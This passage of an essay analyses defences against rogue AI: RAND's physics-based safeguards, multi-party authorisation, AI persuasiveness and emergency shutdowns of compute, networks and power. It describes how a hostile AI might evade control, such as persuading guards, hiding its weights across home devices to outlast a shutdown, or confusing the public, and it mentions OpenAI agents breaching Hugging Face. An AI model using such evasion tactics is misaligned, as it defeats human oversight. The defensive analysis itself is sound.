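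Lawful defenders have advantages too, including money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. Attackers who break the law also leave evidence, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Governments can change the law in an emergency, though Barten and Martin warn that looser rules for defensive AI could themselves be dangerous. The difference in legal freedom matters less in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 mostly obeys the rules and does something nefarious only when it is extremely sure it won't be caught, so an AI police force would have found few offences to act on.

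Barten and Martin also propose the *single domain theorem*: if an attacker can win in any one domain that is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails. This is true more or less by definition, but it conflicts with Buterin's claim to Wiblin that attackers could have the advantage in one domain without dooming the defence, because strong defences elsewhere could compensate. A commenter on the interview asked how good cybersecurity could make up for poor protection against disease.

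It can, if the attacker has to get past both. An AI that must hack a laboratory before it can make a pathogen faces two defences in a row. Suppose an attack has to pass five independent defences, each of which stops half of all attempts. Its chance of success is $1/2^5$, or about 3%. Now suppose there are five separate domains, each protected that well, and victory in any one is enough. An attacker who tries all five has a chance of

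$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{32}\right)^5$$

which is about 15%. More layers within a domain help the defender, while more domains that are each sufficient help the attacker. A superintelligence would also look for a weakness that several layers share, and the layers would then no longer be independent.

Barten and Martin rate biology as currently favouring attackers strongly and cybersecurity as favouring them moderately, but they call these ratings speculative, and their article gives little evidence for them. Ben Pace, a LessWrong user, complained that much of the article read as if an AI had written it. Barten replied that about half was written without AI help and that he and Martin vouched for all of it.

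Seth Herd, who has written about whether solving alignment would be enough for survival, recommended Steven Byrnes' essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). According to Herd, it discusses in some depth how to defend against the misuse of nuclear weapons, which Herd considers the biggest risk. Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* doesn't cover this route, and filters and software patches wouldn't stop an AI from provoking a nuclear war. The later AI Futures scenario avoids part of the problem by assuming that neither misaligned AI can break into any country's nuclear command systems.

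Herd thinks defences like Buterin's could work against AI around human level, but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan far better than people. He expects the defences to provide months to years of extra safety, and thinks that could be crucial.

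## RAND's proposal for safeguards that rest on physical and mathematical limits

Herd's doubt applies to any defence that a cleverer attacker can find a way around. But physical or mathematical limits make some tasks impossible, however intelligent the attacker is. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* presents a hypothesis, first set out in a 2025 RAND report, that people can base reliable safeguards on such limits even against a superintelligence. If the hypothesis is right, defenders don't have to guess a superintelligence's plan, which the chess argument suggests they couldn't do.

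RAND's proposal aims to make an attack slow, expensive and likely to be noticed, so that people have time to respond. It doesn't promise perfect defence. The report builds on a RAND working paper by Geist and Moon, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which looked for fundamental limits on artificial general intelligence. Gruetzemacher, who relies on both papers, explains the strategy as closing off the attacks that are certain to work, so that the AI has to fall back on attacks that might fail or give it away, such as persuading people.

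### From a limit to a safeguard

Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow four concepts from security engineering. A *primitive* is a building block that rests on physics or mathematics, such as a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to undo. A *protocol* is a procedure for using primitives together, such as the order in which two computers exchange keys. *Practices* are the working rules that keep a protocol usable, such as destroying each key after use. A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do, for example that they can read all internet traffic but can't enter the building.

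Judging whether a system is secure requires a threat model, because every safeguard fails against some attacker. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat a superintelligence as an extremely capable attacker that still has limits, and they look for those limits in three places.

The first is *computational complexity*, the number of steps needed to solve a problem. A cipher with a 256-bit key has $2^{256}$ possible keys, or about $10^{77}$. A computer that tested $10^{30}$ keys a second, far more than any existing computer could, would need over $10^{39}$ years to try half of them.

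An intelligent attacker would look for a shortcut instead. Complexity is a strong limit in practice, but nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have no shortcut. *10 quick takes about AGI* also objects that complexity theory is mainly about methods that solve every case of a general problem, so it doesn't show that a particular case is hard. An attacker only has to read one particular message, which may be easy if somebody chose the key carelessly.

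*Information theory* limits what anyone can learn from the data they have and how much they can send through a channel. Suppose a developer connects an AI to the outside world by a line that carries only 1,000 bits a second. Copying a terabyte of model weights over it would take about 250 years. But the AI could still send the text of about ten long novels every day, which is more than enough to leak a stolen password or try to persuade someone.

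Finally, an AI has to *manipulate the physical world* to change anything in it. It cannot move a locked switch by reasoning alone, because that takes a hand or a motor. *Air-gapped* computers, which have no network connection, rely on this limit, as do *Faraday cages*, which are metal enclosures that block radio waves.

The limits on forecasting described in the discussion of chess also help defenders. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* attributes these limits partly to heat and quantum effects. Defenders can use the same effects to generate random numbers that an attacker can't guess, and RAND's main example depends on such numbers.

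### Alice, Bob and AIvan

In the example, Alice sends Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater keep raising AIvan's assumed powers, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders respond with more layers of protection. Each layer still leaves an opening for a stronger attacker:

| Layer | What it prevents | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
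| Keys kept offline | Copying the key over a network | Picking up radio signals that leak from the machine using the key |
| Faraday shielding | Picking up those signals | Breaking the cipher with a quantum computer |
| Post-quantum algorithms, designed to resist quantum computers | The known quantum attacks | A mathematical shortcut that nobody has found |
| One-time pad made from true randomness | Breaking the cipher with any amount of computing | Getting the pad or the message from a device or a person |

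The one-time pad is simple enough to work by hand. Alice and Bob number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and share a secret list of random numbers, the pad. Alice adds the next number on the pad to each letter, and subtracts 26 if the total is above 25. Suppose she wants to send STOP:

| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Fourth letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | S (18) | T (19) | O (14) | P (15) |
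| Pad | 9 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| What she sends | B (1) | W (22) | K (10) | A (0) |

Bob subtracts the pad and gets STOP. AIvan sees BWKA and can easily try all 456,976 possible pads. The pad 9, 3, 22, 11 gives STOP, but the pad 5, 22, 2, 7 gives WAIT, and every other four-letter combination turns up exactly once. AIvan has no reason to prefer one pad to another, because Alice and Bob chose theirs at random.

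The general proof is short. Let $P(m)$ be the probability that AIvan gave to a message $m$ of $n$ letters before intercepting anything, and let $c$ be the text it intercepts. Whatever the message was, exactly one of the $26^n$ pads would have produced $c$, so

$$P(m\mid c)=\frac{P(c\mid m)\,P(m)}{P(c)}=\frac{26^{-n}\,P(m)}{26^{-n}}=P(m)$$

AIvan ends up with the same probabilities it started with. The mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949, which holds however intelligent the attacker is and however much computing power it has. AIvan still learns when Alice sent a message and how long it was, though she can hide the length by making all her messages equally long.

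This secrecy requires a pad as long as all the messages put together, and Alice can't use any part of it twice. If she does, AIvan can subtract one intercepted text from the other. The pad cancels out and leaves the difference between the two messages, which is often enough to work out both. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviets had reused pages of their pads.

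Someone also has to deliver the pad securely, usually by hand. An hour of video at two megabits a second uses 900 megabytes of the pad. One drive could hold a year's supply for two people, but 1,000 offices that all need to talk privately to one another would need 499,500 pads, one for each pair.

Secrecy alone doesn't stop AIvan from changing the message. If it guesses that BWKA means STOP, it can shift the letters forward by 4, 7, 20 and 4 places and send Bob FDEE. Bob would then decrypt the message as WAIT, even though AIvan never saw the pad. Alice can prevent this by attaching an authentication code, a short tag that she calculates from the message and further secret random numbers. AIvan could then forge a message only by a lucky guess, but it could still cut the line.

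New physics wouldn't change the arithmetic of the pad, but it might let AIvan read the pad through a shield or predict numbers that everybody thought were random. The last layer is therefore unbreakable only if AIvan's new powers don't reach the places where people make and keep the pads.

### Guards who can be persuaded

AIvan's easiest option might be to ask Bob what the message was. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people *side channels*, meaning ways around a security protocol. They expect persuasion to be unreliable for the AI, because a person might refuse and report the attempt.

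In role-play experiments more than a decade ago, Yudkowsky played a superintelligence confined to a computer and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. He often won, which helped persuade many people in AI safety that confinement was hopeless. But some gatekeepers held out. Several gatekeepers together could be a good defence, even though a single one who sometimes gives in is a poor one.

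Under *multi-party authorisation*, several people must approve an action before it can happen. If each of $n$ guards gives in with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all of them give in with probability $p^n$. With five guards and a 10% chance for each, all five give in once in 100,000 attempts. If the AI can persuade each guard half the time, it would take 20 guards to bring its chance of persuading them all below one in a million.

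Adding guards also makes legitimate actions harder. If each of the five is unavailable 5% of the time, at least one will be missing 23% of the time. Defenders can require only some of the guards by using *secret sharing*. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each guard knows one point on the line. Any two guards can draw the line and find the secret, but one guard alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

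More complicated curves can require three guards, or any other number. If any three of the five are enough, the system is unavailable only about 0.1% of the time. But the AI's chance of getting the secret rises from 0.001% to about 0.9%, because it can fail with two guards and still get it.

These calculations assume that the guards' decisions are independent. The full RAND report concludes that the defenders can reliably make AIvan's chance of success vanishingly small, which would be wrong if one argument worked on everybody. Let $r$ be the chance that AIvan has such an argument. If it doesn't, each guard still gives in independently with probability $p$. The chance that all $n$ give in is then

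$$r+(1-r)p^n$$

If $r$ is 2% and $p$ is 10%, the AI's chance falls from about 12% with one guard to 2.1% with three. More guards hardly help, because the chance can't fall below 2%.

Even an ordinary deception, such as a forged order or a faked emergency, could convince every guard who trusts the same source of information. Defenders can lower $r$ by choosing guards from different organisations, giving them separate sources of information, and making them meet in person before they approve anything.

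Having several guards also makes it more likely that somebody reports the AI. Suppose AIvan approaches the guards one at a time, each guard has a 10% chance of giving in, and 80% of those who refuse report the attempt. The first conversation alone has a 72% chance of exposing it. This works only if the guards realise that someone is trying to manipulate them.

### How persuasive AI is already

The best recent evidence on AI persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The team, mostly from Oxford and AISI, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The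 team compared the changes with those after a chat about a neutral topic:

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions, and the researchers gave them several advantages. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. In the first two experiments, no one had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average, before or after coaching.

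In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

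This suggests that letting the guards receive only short messages, after a delay, would be a cheap way to protect them. It would work like the slow line for model weights, but it is much less certain, since a more persuasive AI might need fewer words. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a persuasive AI still has to reach its target. Defenders could make that harder by keeping the guards' identities secret.

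The study can't supply a value for $p$. Participants had no duty to resist and lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, whereas a guard would be breaking a rule and might lose their job. On the other hand, the AIs in the experiments weren't superintelligent, and some were already old in 2026.

The AI had a significant lead on all ten policies and in 45 of the 49 groups of participants the researchers examined. This is a little worrying for independence, since it suggests that mixing guards of different ages and political views may not do much to protect them.

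In the attitude experiments, the AI's effect on participants' attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. Even short-lived persuasion can be dangerous, though, because a guard's approval may take only a minute.

### Safeguards that people have already beaten

RAND's report suggests that many existing safeguards for information might be enough to keep out even an arbitrarily intelligent AI. This is hard to accept, because people have beaten most of them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, got into computers with no internet connection. People can carry data out of a shielded room, and criminals often get around good encryption by tricking someone into revealing a password.

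In these cases the attackers went around the limit without breaking it. Stuxnet couldn't cross the air gap by itself and probably got in on a USB drive that somebody plugged in. Vermeer and Heitzenrater can reply that they expect this, since an attacker that can't get through has to use people or physical access and may be noticed. But Stuxnet spread for about a year before security researchers identified it in 2010. Forcing an AI to take risks helps only if someone is watching for the signs, and OpenAI's record in July shows that even a clear alert may not be enough.

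Time is another problem. RAND accepts that engineers would have to reassess security repeatedly and thoroughly, which could take years. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a few months, most of this work would come too late. Defenders could start with measures that don't need updating for every new model, such as switches that can only be moved by hand.

Gruetzemacher thinks this kind of work can begin now and is politically easier than slowing AI down. He warns that safeguards designed against human attackers may be too weak to stop an AI, and he isn't sure which organisation could manage such a large effort.

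The number of things to protect is a more serious difficulty. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and an AI could also misuse chemical plants, water supplies or self-driving cars. Posting several guards at every dangerous machine isn't realistic.

Gruetzemacher suggests rules that would cover whole classes of equipment. For example, a rule could require autonomous robots to get regular cryptographic authorisation from a centre that people control, with the check built into the hardware so that software can't override it. If each authorisation lasted 24 hours, people could stop a million robots within a day by issuing no new authorisations. An AI that wanted to keep the robots running would have to steal the signing key, deceive the people who hold it, or build robots without the check.

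Defenders can apply this rule without knowing what an AI would do with the robots, but only if they have thought of robots. Gruetzemacher wants experts to draw up an exhaustive list of the conditions under which people could still regain control, and expects them to keep revising it. That list would probably also miss an unforeseen route. For instance, an AI that invented a new kind of weapon in its own laboratory might not need to get past any of the protected equipment.

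These safeguards have a major advantage over alignment and control by the developer, because they protect the target no matter who built the AI or whether someone stole it. They would work against an open-weight model, and against a government or company that used an obedient AI to seize power.

### Protecting a secret and protecting a civilisation

RAND's example does show that a superintelligence can't defeat every safeguard. If the pad is random and stays secret, AIvan will never work out the message from the intercepted text, no matter how intelligent it is.

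But Alice and Bob have an unusually easy task. They know exactly what they want to protect, which is a single message. They also don't need AIvan for anything, whereas most people and companies want AI's help. If Alice asks an AI to draft her message, the AI has the text before she encrypts it.

A civilisation also has many more places where a defence can fail. Suppose a successful attack on any one of 1,000 facilities could cause a catastrophe, and multi-party authorisation reduces the chance of success at each to 0.1%. If the AI attacks all of them and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The defenders would probably notice some of the failed attacks, but they would have to respond before one succeeded.

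The approach is therefore most promising for a few things that AI has no need to touch, such as the signing key for robots or the remaining stocks of smallpox virus. Few people need access to these, and requiring several of them to meet first does little harm. Nuclear weapons are harder to protect this way because governments want to be able to launch them within minutes, and every additional guard could delay a launch.

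## Shutting down computing, networks or power in an emergency

Each of RAND's safeguards protects one thing, which somebody has to think of beforehand. An emergency shutdown acts on the AI itself, so the people who carry it out don't need to know what the AI was planning. Whether an AI is designing a pathogen, robbing a bank or writing to a senator, it runs on computers that need electricity, and it can't reach anybody without a network.

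In May 2026, Gruetzemacher published a framework for such emergencies. It lists five things an AI needs, roughly in order of how much shutting each one down would harm people: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. An AI may need only some of these to survive in one region. People currently do most of the work that robots and factories would do for an AI, such as replacing broken chips, so those two matter mainly for a later AI that intends to operate without people.

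### Three classes of response

The plan covers only incidents that people can still recover from, though at extreme cost. Gruetzemacher treats accidents and adversaries differently.

Accidents call for *circuit breakers*, which are easy to reset and act automatically, without anyone having to work out who is to blame. American stock exchanges have one that normally stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. If AI agents are draining a market by reacting to one another, cutting the links between them ends the problem. A breaker should also fail safe, so that the agents stay disconnected if the breaker stops working.

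An AI working against people would look for another network link or wait for systems to be reset. Officials would therefore take increasingly severe steps, each requiring more senior approval, and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

| Class | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch more closely, isolate particular systems, use other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve the next step |
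| 1 | Divide or shut down networks, deny it computing, act with other countries | Regulators order emergency shutdowns and divide the national network |
| 2 | Shut down power and factories, accepting catastrophic harm | Several countries shut down together and disconnect shared infrastructure |

Class 0 goes up to closing a single data centre. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to require closing only two or three, because an AI that has spread beyond one has probably spread much further. Officials would then have to go straight from inconveniencing one company to disrupting a country's networks. A Class 1 response could shut down considerably more computers than the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights.

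A shutdown is least disruptive just after a capable AI has escaped, before it has spare copies and computers. Gruetzemacher calls this the *self-exfiltration window*. But the AI has done very little by then, so this is also when officials have the least evidence against it.

His suggested threshold could make this worse. He would use a class of measures once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly the damage the measures would cause. If officials count only the damage so far, they would act far too late against the AI in *AI 2027*, which does almost nothing visibly harmful for years and then kills nearly everyone. They would have to count the damage they expect the AI to do, and people will disagree about that.

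### Removing the AI before the power comes back

Switching off the computers doesn't delete what is stored on them. If people restore everything without removing the AI, they face the same threat again, and the AI may have learned how they respond. Gruetzemacher therefore separates *containment*, which stops the AI from operating freely, from *threat neutralization*, which removes it.

For example, he writes, an AI might survive by splitting its weights among many people's home devices before the shutdown and leaving a small program to monitor the news. When the news suggests that the restrictions are easing, the program would reassemble the AI.

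An AI's weights could easily be stored across home devices. A terabyte of weights divided among 1,000 devices is a gigabyte each, which takes under seven minutes to download at 20 megabits a second. But the AI would run very slowly, because the devices would have to keep exchanging data over home connections. Shutting down data centres could therefore greatly weaken an AI without eliminating it.

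Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" for checks before they return to normal work. He thinks the only certain method is to leave some of the systems off permanently or replace them, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had already come close to ending civilisation. A hidden AI would show no sign of its presence, and people would be strongly tempted to switch everything back on.

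Nobody knows how long a thorough search would take. In July, OpenAI took nine days to find the last running version of a model on its own computers, even though the model wasn't hiding. The unknown search time is a serious gap in the framework, since the harm from a blackout depends mostly on how long it lasts.

### RAND's options for a rogue AI

Most plans assume that people know which computers to switch off. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options that the United States could pursue alone and at short notice if people don't know which ones. In its scenario, an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens the survival of the American government or of people generally.

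The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. Even then, many computers might survive, because buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows cut it to a tenth, and large data centres may also be well shielded.

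Power lines are more vulnerable because long wires pick up more energy. The attack might therefore spare the AI's computers and wreck the grid that people need to fight the AI. It would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but payments, traffic control, public safety and much of industry depend on it. It is also hard to do, because its designers gave it no central switch. Vermeer examines three ways:

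- Stopping the systems that direct traffic between networks would require control of nearly all the big backbone companies, most of them probably outside the United States.
- Disabling the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, would be easier. Nine of the 12 organisations at its root have their headquarters in the United States and the rest are in allied countries. But names are a convenience for people, and an AI could use the numbers.
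- Physically disconnecting the internet would mean sending thousands of people to hundreds of sites. There are over 1,000 exchange points and, counting planned ones, over 600 undersea cables, besides satellites and private networks. Disconnecting the busiest would slow traffic badly without stopping it.

All three would hinder the AI without removing it, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet.

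The last option is to release other AI tools against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto its computers and use up the processing time, while a "hunter/killer" would find the rogue and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer would need enough freedom to beat the rogue while still obeying people, and he suspects that this is impossible. Its advantage is that it could lawfully use whole data centres, while the rogue would have to use whatever computers it could find.

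Vermeer suggests using the tools first and then cutting the internet, with the nuclear pulse as a last resort. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the paper for RAND, would use the tools mainly after containment, because they don't immediately cut off anything the AI needs. That seems the safer order when time is short. But a hunter/killer can't travel through a network that is shut down, so people would have to carry it from site to site or reopen the network piece by piece.

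Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, that countries need to plan together beforehand, and that prevention therefore matters most. His paper is good evidence against relying on the United States to stop such an AI at the last minute, but much weaker evidence against earlier shutdowns, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. He would probably prefer local measures wherever people can identify the targets.

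### How long a country can manage without power

In 2011 the German parliament's technology assessment office studied what would happen if several German states lost power for at least two weeks. It found that services would fail at very different speeds:

| Service | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Most home phones and internet connections | They fail at once |
| Most petrol stations | They close at once, because the pumps need power |
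| Mobile phone networks | Minutes to a few hours |
| Food in shops | A few days |
| Hospitals | A few days of limited work, on generators |
| Medical care as a whole | Largely collapses within a week |

The study assumed that the rest of Germany still had electricity and could send help, but a Class 2 shutdown might leave nobody able to send any. Gruetzemacher warns that such a shutdown could disrupt water, food and medical supplies for billions of people, and that losing digital systems for days could by itself break supply chains.

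An orderly switch-off shouldn't damage equipment the way a disaster can. Operators can close the switches again later, whereas a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. But restoring a grid takes time, because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with a few that don't, often hydroelectric ones, and add the others gradually, a process called a *black start*.

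Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids after a blackout in April 2025. Most customers had power again by the next morning, but Spain had help from power lines to France and Morocco, and no country would have such help in a worldwide shutdown.

Being able to run equipment by hand helps a lot. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches themselves, restoring power within hours while their computers were still down. A company that no longer has manual controls, or people who know how to use them, couldn't do this. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that trained people may be scarce after an attack if robots have taken over much of the repair work. They also worry about robots with powerful onboard computers, which could presumably keep working without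 a network until their batteries ran out.

Gruetzemacher wants every large energy system to have a physical shutdown that people control and that cannot be bypassed through software. Restarting the system would require two people on site. Without that requirement, an AI that had got into the control system could undo the shutdown.

He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on this work. Germany does store grain, rice and pulses for emergencies, but people can't eat the grain until it is milled, which takes power. Medicines such as insulin are harder to store because they expire and need to stay cold. Hospitals and pharmacies would need reserves nearby, with refrigerators that can run without the grid.

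Government also has to be able to work offline, which requires paper contact lists, radios that don't depend on the phone network, and a way to prove that an order is genuine. Gruetzemacher suggests that operators might need standing instructions to shut down if they can't reach anyone in charge. That would stop an AI from paralysing the response by cutting communications, but it would also let an AI or a hostile state cause a blackout by cutting the phone lines.

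### When leaders would order it

Preparation saves lives during a shutdown, and it also changes when a shutdown is worth ordering. Let $p$ be the chance that the threat is real, $s$ the chance that a shutdown would stop it, $L$ the number of people the AI would otherwise kill, and $D$ the number the shutdown itself would kill. If leaders want to minimise expected deaths, they should order the shutdown when

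$$p>\frac{D}{sL}$$

Suppose an AI would kill a billion people and a shutdown would stop it half the time. If the blackout would kill 50 million, leaders should act only if they think there is more than a 10% chance that the threat is real. If food stores, generators and manual controls cut those deaths to five million, the threshold falls to 1%. These numbers are invented, but in general a country that is better able to survive a blackout can justify acting earlier.

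The threat of a shutdown could also deter an AI. But Gruetzemacher points out that the threat has to be credible, and an AI might reasonably doubt that any government would risk killing millions of its own citizens.

However, acting on weaker evidence means more false alarms. Suppose a real emergency occurs on one day in 10,000, and a warning system catches every one but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Only about 9% of its alarms are then real. On that evidence, the unprepared country in the example should wait for more, while the prepared one should shut down at once. But the prepared country would have about ten needless blackouts for each real emergency, each killing five million people. Shutting down would still reduce expected deaths, because each real emergency puts a billion lives at risk. But a government would be unlikely to survive a second false alarm, and the public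 would probably ignore any later order to shut down.

That is why Gruetzemacher mostly rules out automatic triggers for Class 2 and asks for extremely strong verification first, though he admits that officials may not be able to get that verification quickly. The better response to a doubtful alarm is a step that causes little disruption and can be reversed, such as disconnecting one data centre for an hour while people investigate.

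### Why shutting AI down is harder than it sounds

Christiano discussed this problem in his second lecture, on 10 November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano expects an AI resisting control to recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then took dramatic action to shut it down, the AI could confuse the public about whether the AI itself was the problem or whether a government or technology company was abusing AI.

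The confusion would be dangerous because people would have good reasons for it. A government using AI to seize power might also cut the networks and claim that an AI had gone rogue, and engineers who refused such an order could be defending democracy. A large shutdown also needs many people to obey, from data centre staff to regional grid operators, when they can't easily check what they have been told.

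Governments could reduce the problem by saying in advance what evidence would justify a shutdown and who outside government has to confirm it. This would work badly if the AI had influenced those people too. Christiano's argument applies most strongly to a national blackout and least to a developer switching off its own data centre, which a few employees can do before any public debate begins.

People would still have to notice the problem in time. According to Gibbs, Christiano described a scenario in which AI goes from having moderate effects to being "superhuman" in a few months. Gruetzemacher says his plan should work even if detection is poor. But it can't work if people discover the problem only after the AI no longer needs anything they control.

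Stolen or publicly downloaded copies are a problem long before that. Shutting down the original could leave the world with only those unsupervised copies and without the best AI available for defence.

An AI may also become indispensable without doing anything wrong. If hospitals, banks and the grid all come to rely on it, switching it off would kill more people each year, and leaders would demand more evidence before doing so. Gruetzemacher calls the gradual version of this *slow capture*, in which people lose both the skills to manage without AI and the institutions that could decide to stop it. No circuit breaker would trip, because nothing sudden happens. The remedy would have to be something like a regular drill in which a hospital or grid operator works for a day without AI. Drills cost money and would be most disruptive for the operators who rely most on AI.

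Competition between countries adds to the pressure against shutting down. BetaKit reports that Christiano also sees risks in not using AI while other people and nations do. A country that shut down alone might save itself from its own AI but fall behind a rival that kept its systems on. According to Gibbs, Christiano thinks a likely path to disaster is that the United States decides development is unsafe only after an adversary has the technology.

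No government can order a shutdown in another country. Gruetzemacher says that a single nation couldn't manage a widespread incident without either getting other nations' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. If one country refused to shut down, the AI could survive there and return when the others reconnected. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore proposes that countries jointly build an "off switch" before they need it, meaning the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activity. Countries could later use the switch to enforce a global moratorium, so governments that oppose a moratorium may refuse to build it.

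### Laws and exercises by late 2026

The US Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. It is unclear whether an escaped AI built by an American company would count as a threat of war, and lawyers might have to settle the question within hours. Since 2015 the energy secretary has been able to issue emergency orders when the president declares a grid security emergency. Congress meant those orders to protect or restore the power supply, so the legal basis for using them to cut it off would be weak.

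Newer laws deal with AI directly, but mostly cover single systems or companies. The EU's AI Act will require that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, once its rules for those systems take effect. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. The state's later law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In July OpenAI's agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours, which is shorter than either deadline.

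RAND has rehearsed the shutdown decision in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. In four runs, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents that also controlled robots, drones and the control systems for water and power. Smith and colleagues conclude that a government in this position would need good analysis of the attack, resilient infrastructure and a plan prepared beforehand. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) makes non-binding recommendations that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and that countries coordinate better.

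Power companies have more practice. North American grid operators must have plans for a black start, which means restarting the grid from nothing, and every two years the industry runs GridEx, a large exercise that simulates cyber and physical attacks. In November 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held an exercise on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, in which engineers had to black-start a small grid while a team of hackers kept trying to bring it down again. Operators would face a similar problem if they restored power before anyone had removed the AI, though the hackers on Plum Island were human and stopped when the exercise ended.

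## What closing some routes achieves: the cases compared

Every defence described so far leaves some routes open. Whether closing the others lowers the total risk depends on how the attacker responds. Nobody has data on AIs switching between routes to catastrophe, but economists have studied how terrorists responded when governments made particular attacks harder.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

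American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports in other countries soon did the same. Before that, there had been more than 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to estimate the detectors' effect. They analysed several kinds of attack together to see whether terrorists switched between them.

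After airports installed metal detectors, terrorists switched to other kinds of attack. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports estimates that hijackings fell by 14 a quarter, while hostage-takings that didn't involve planes rose by almost 12 and assassinations by 7. That is about 19 extra attacks for 14 prevented. These figures don't prove that the detectors made things worse, because threats also became rarer and a hijacking usually endangers more people than a kidnapping. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since an earlier study that Sandler worked on put the drop in hijackings at almost 11 a quarter.

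According to Bocchino's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders later described the result as one-for-one substitution that left the total number of incidents unchanged. That is roughly right for hostage-taking, but the evidence is too thin for such a definite claim. In *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven contained moderately rigorous evaluations. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, they pooled five studies of airport security and found that hijackings fell by about 6 per period and other attacks rose by about 7, with no statistically significant change overall. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are hardly independent.

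Substitution can also make attacks deadlier. After the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. But terrorists assassinated more diplomats and soldiers outside the embassies. Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, note that the embassy attacks had usually injured nobody.

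Some hijackers had no alternative in mind. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) studied hijackers with different motives and found that new attempts became less likely once metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. Many hijackers of the late 1960s just wanted to get to Cuba, and kidnapping a diplomat instead would not have got them there.

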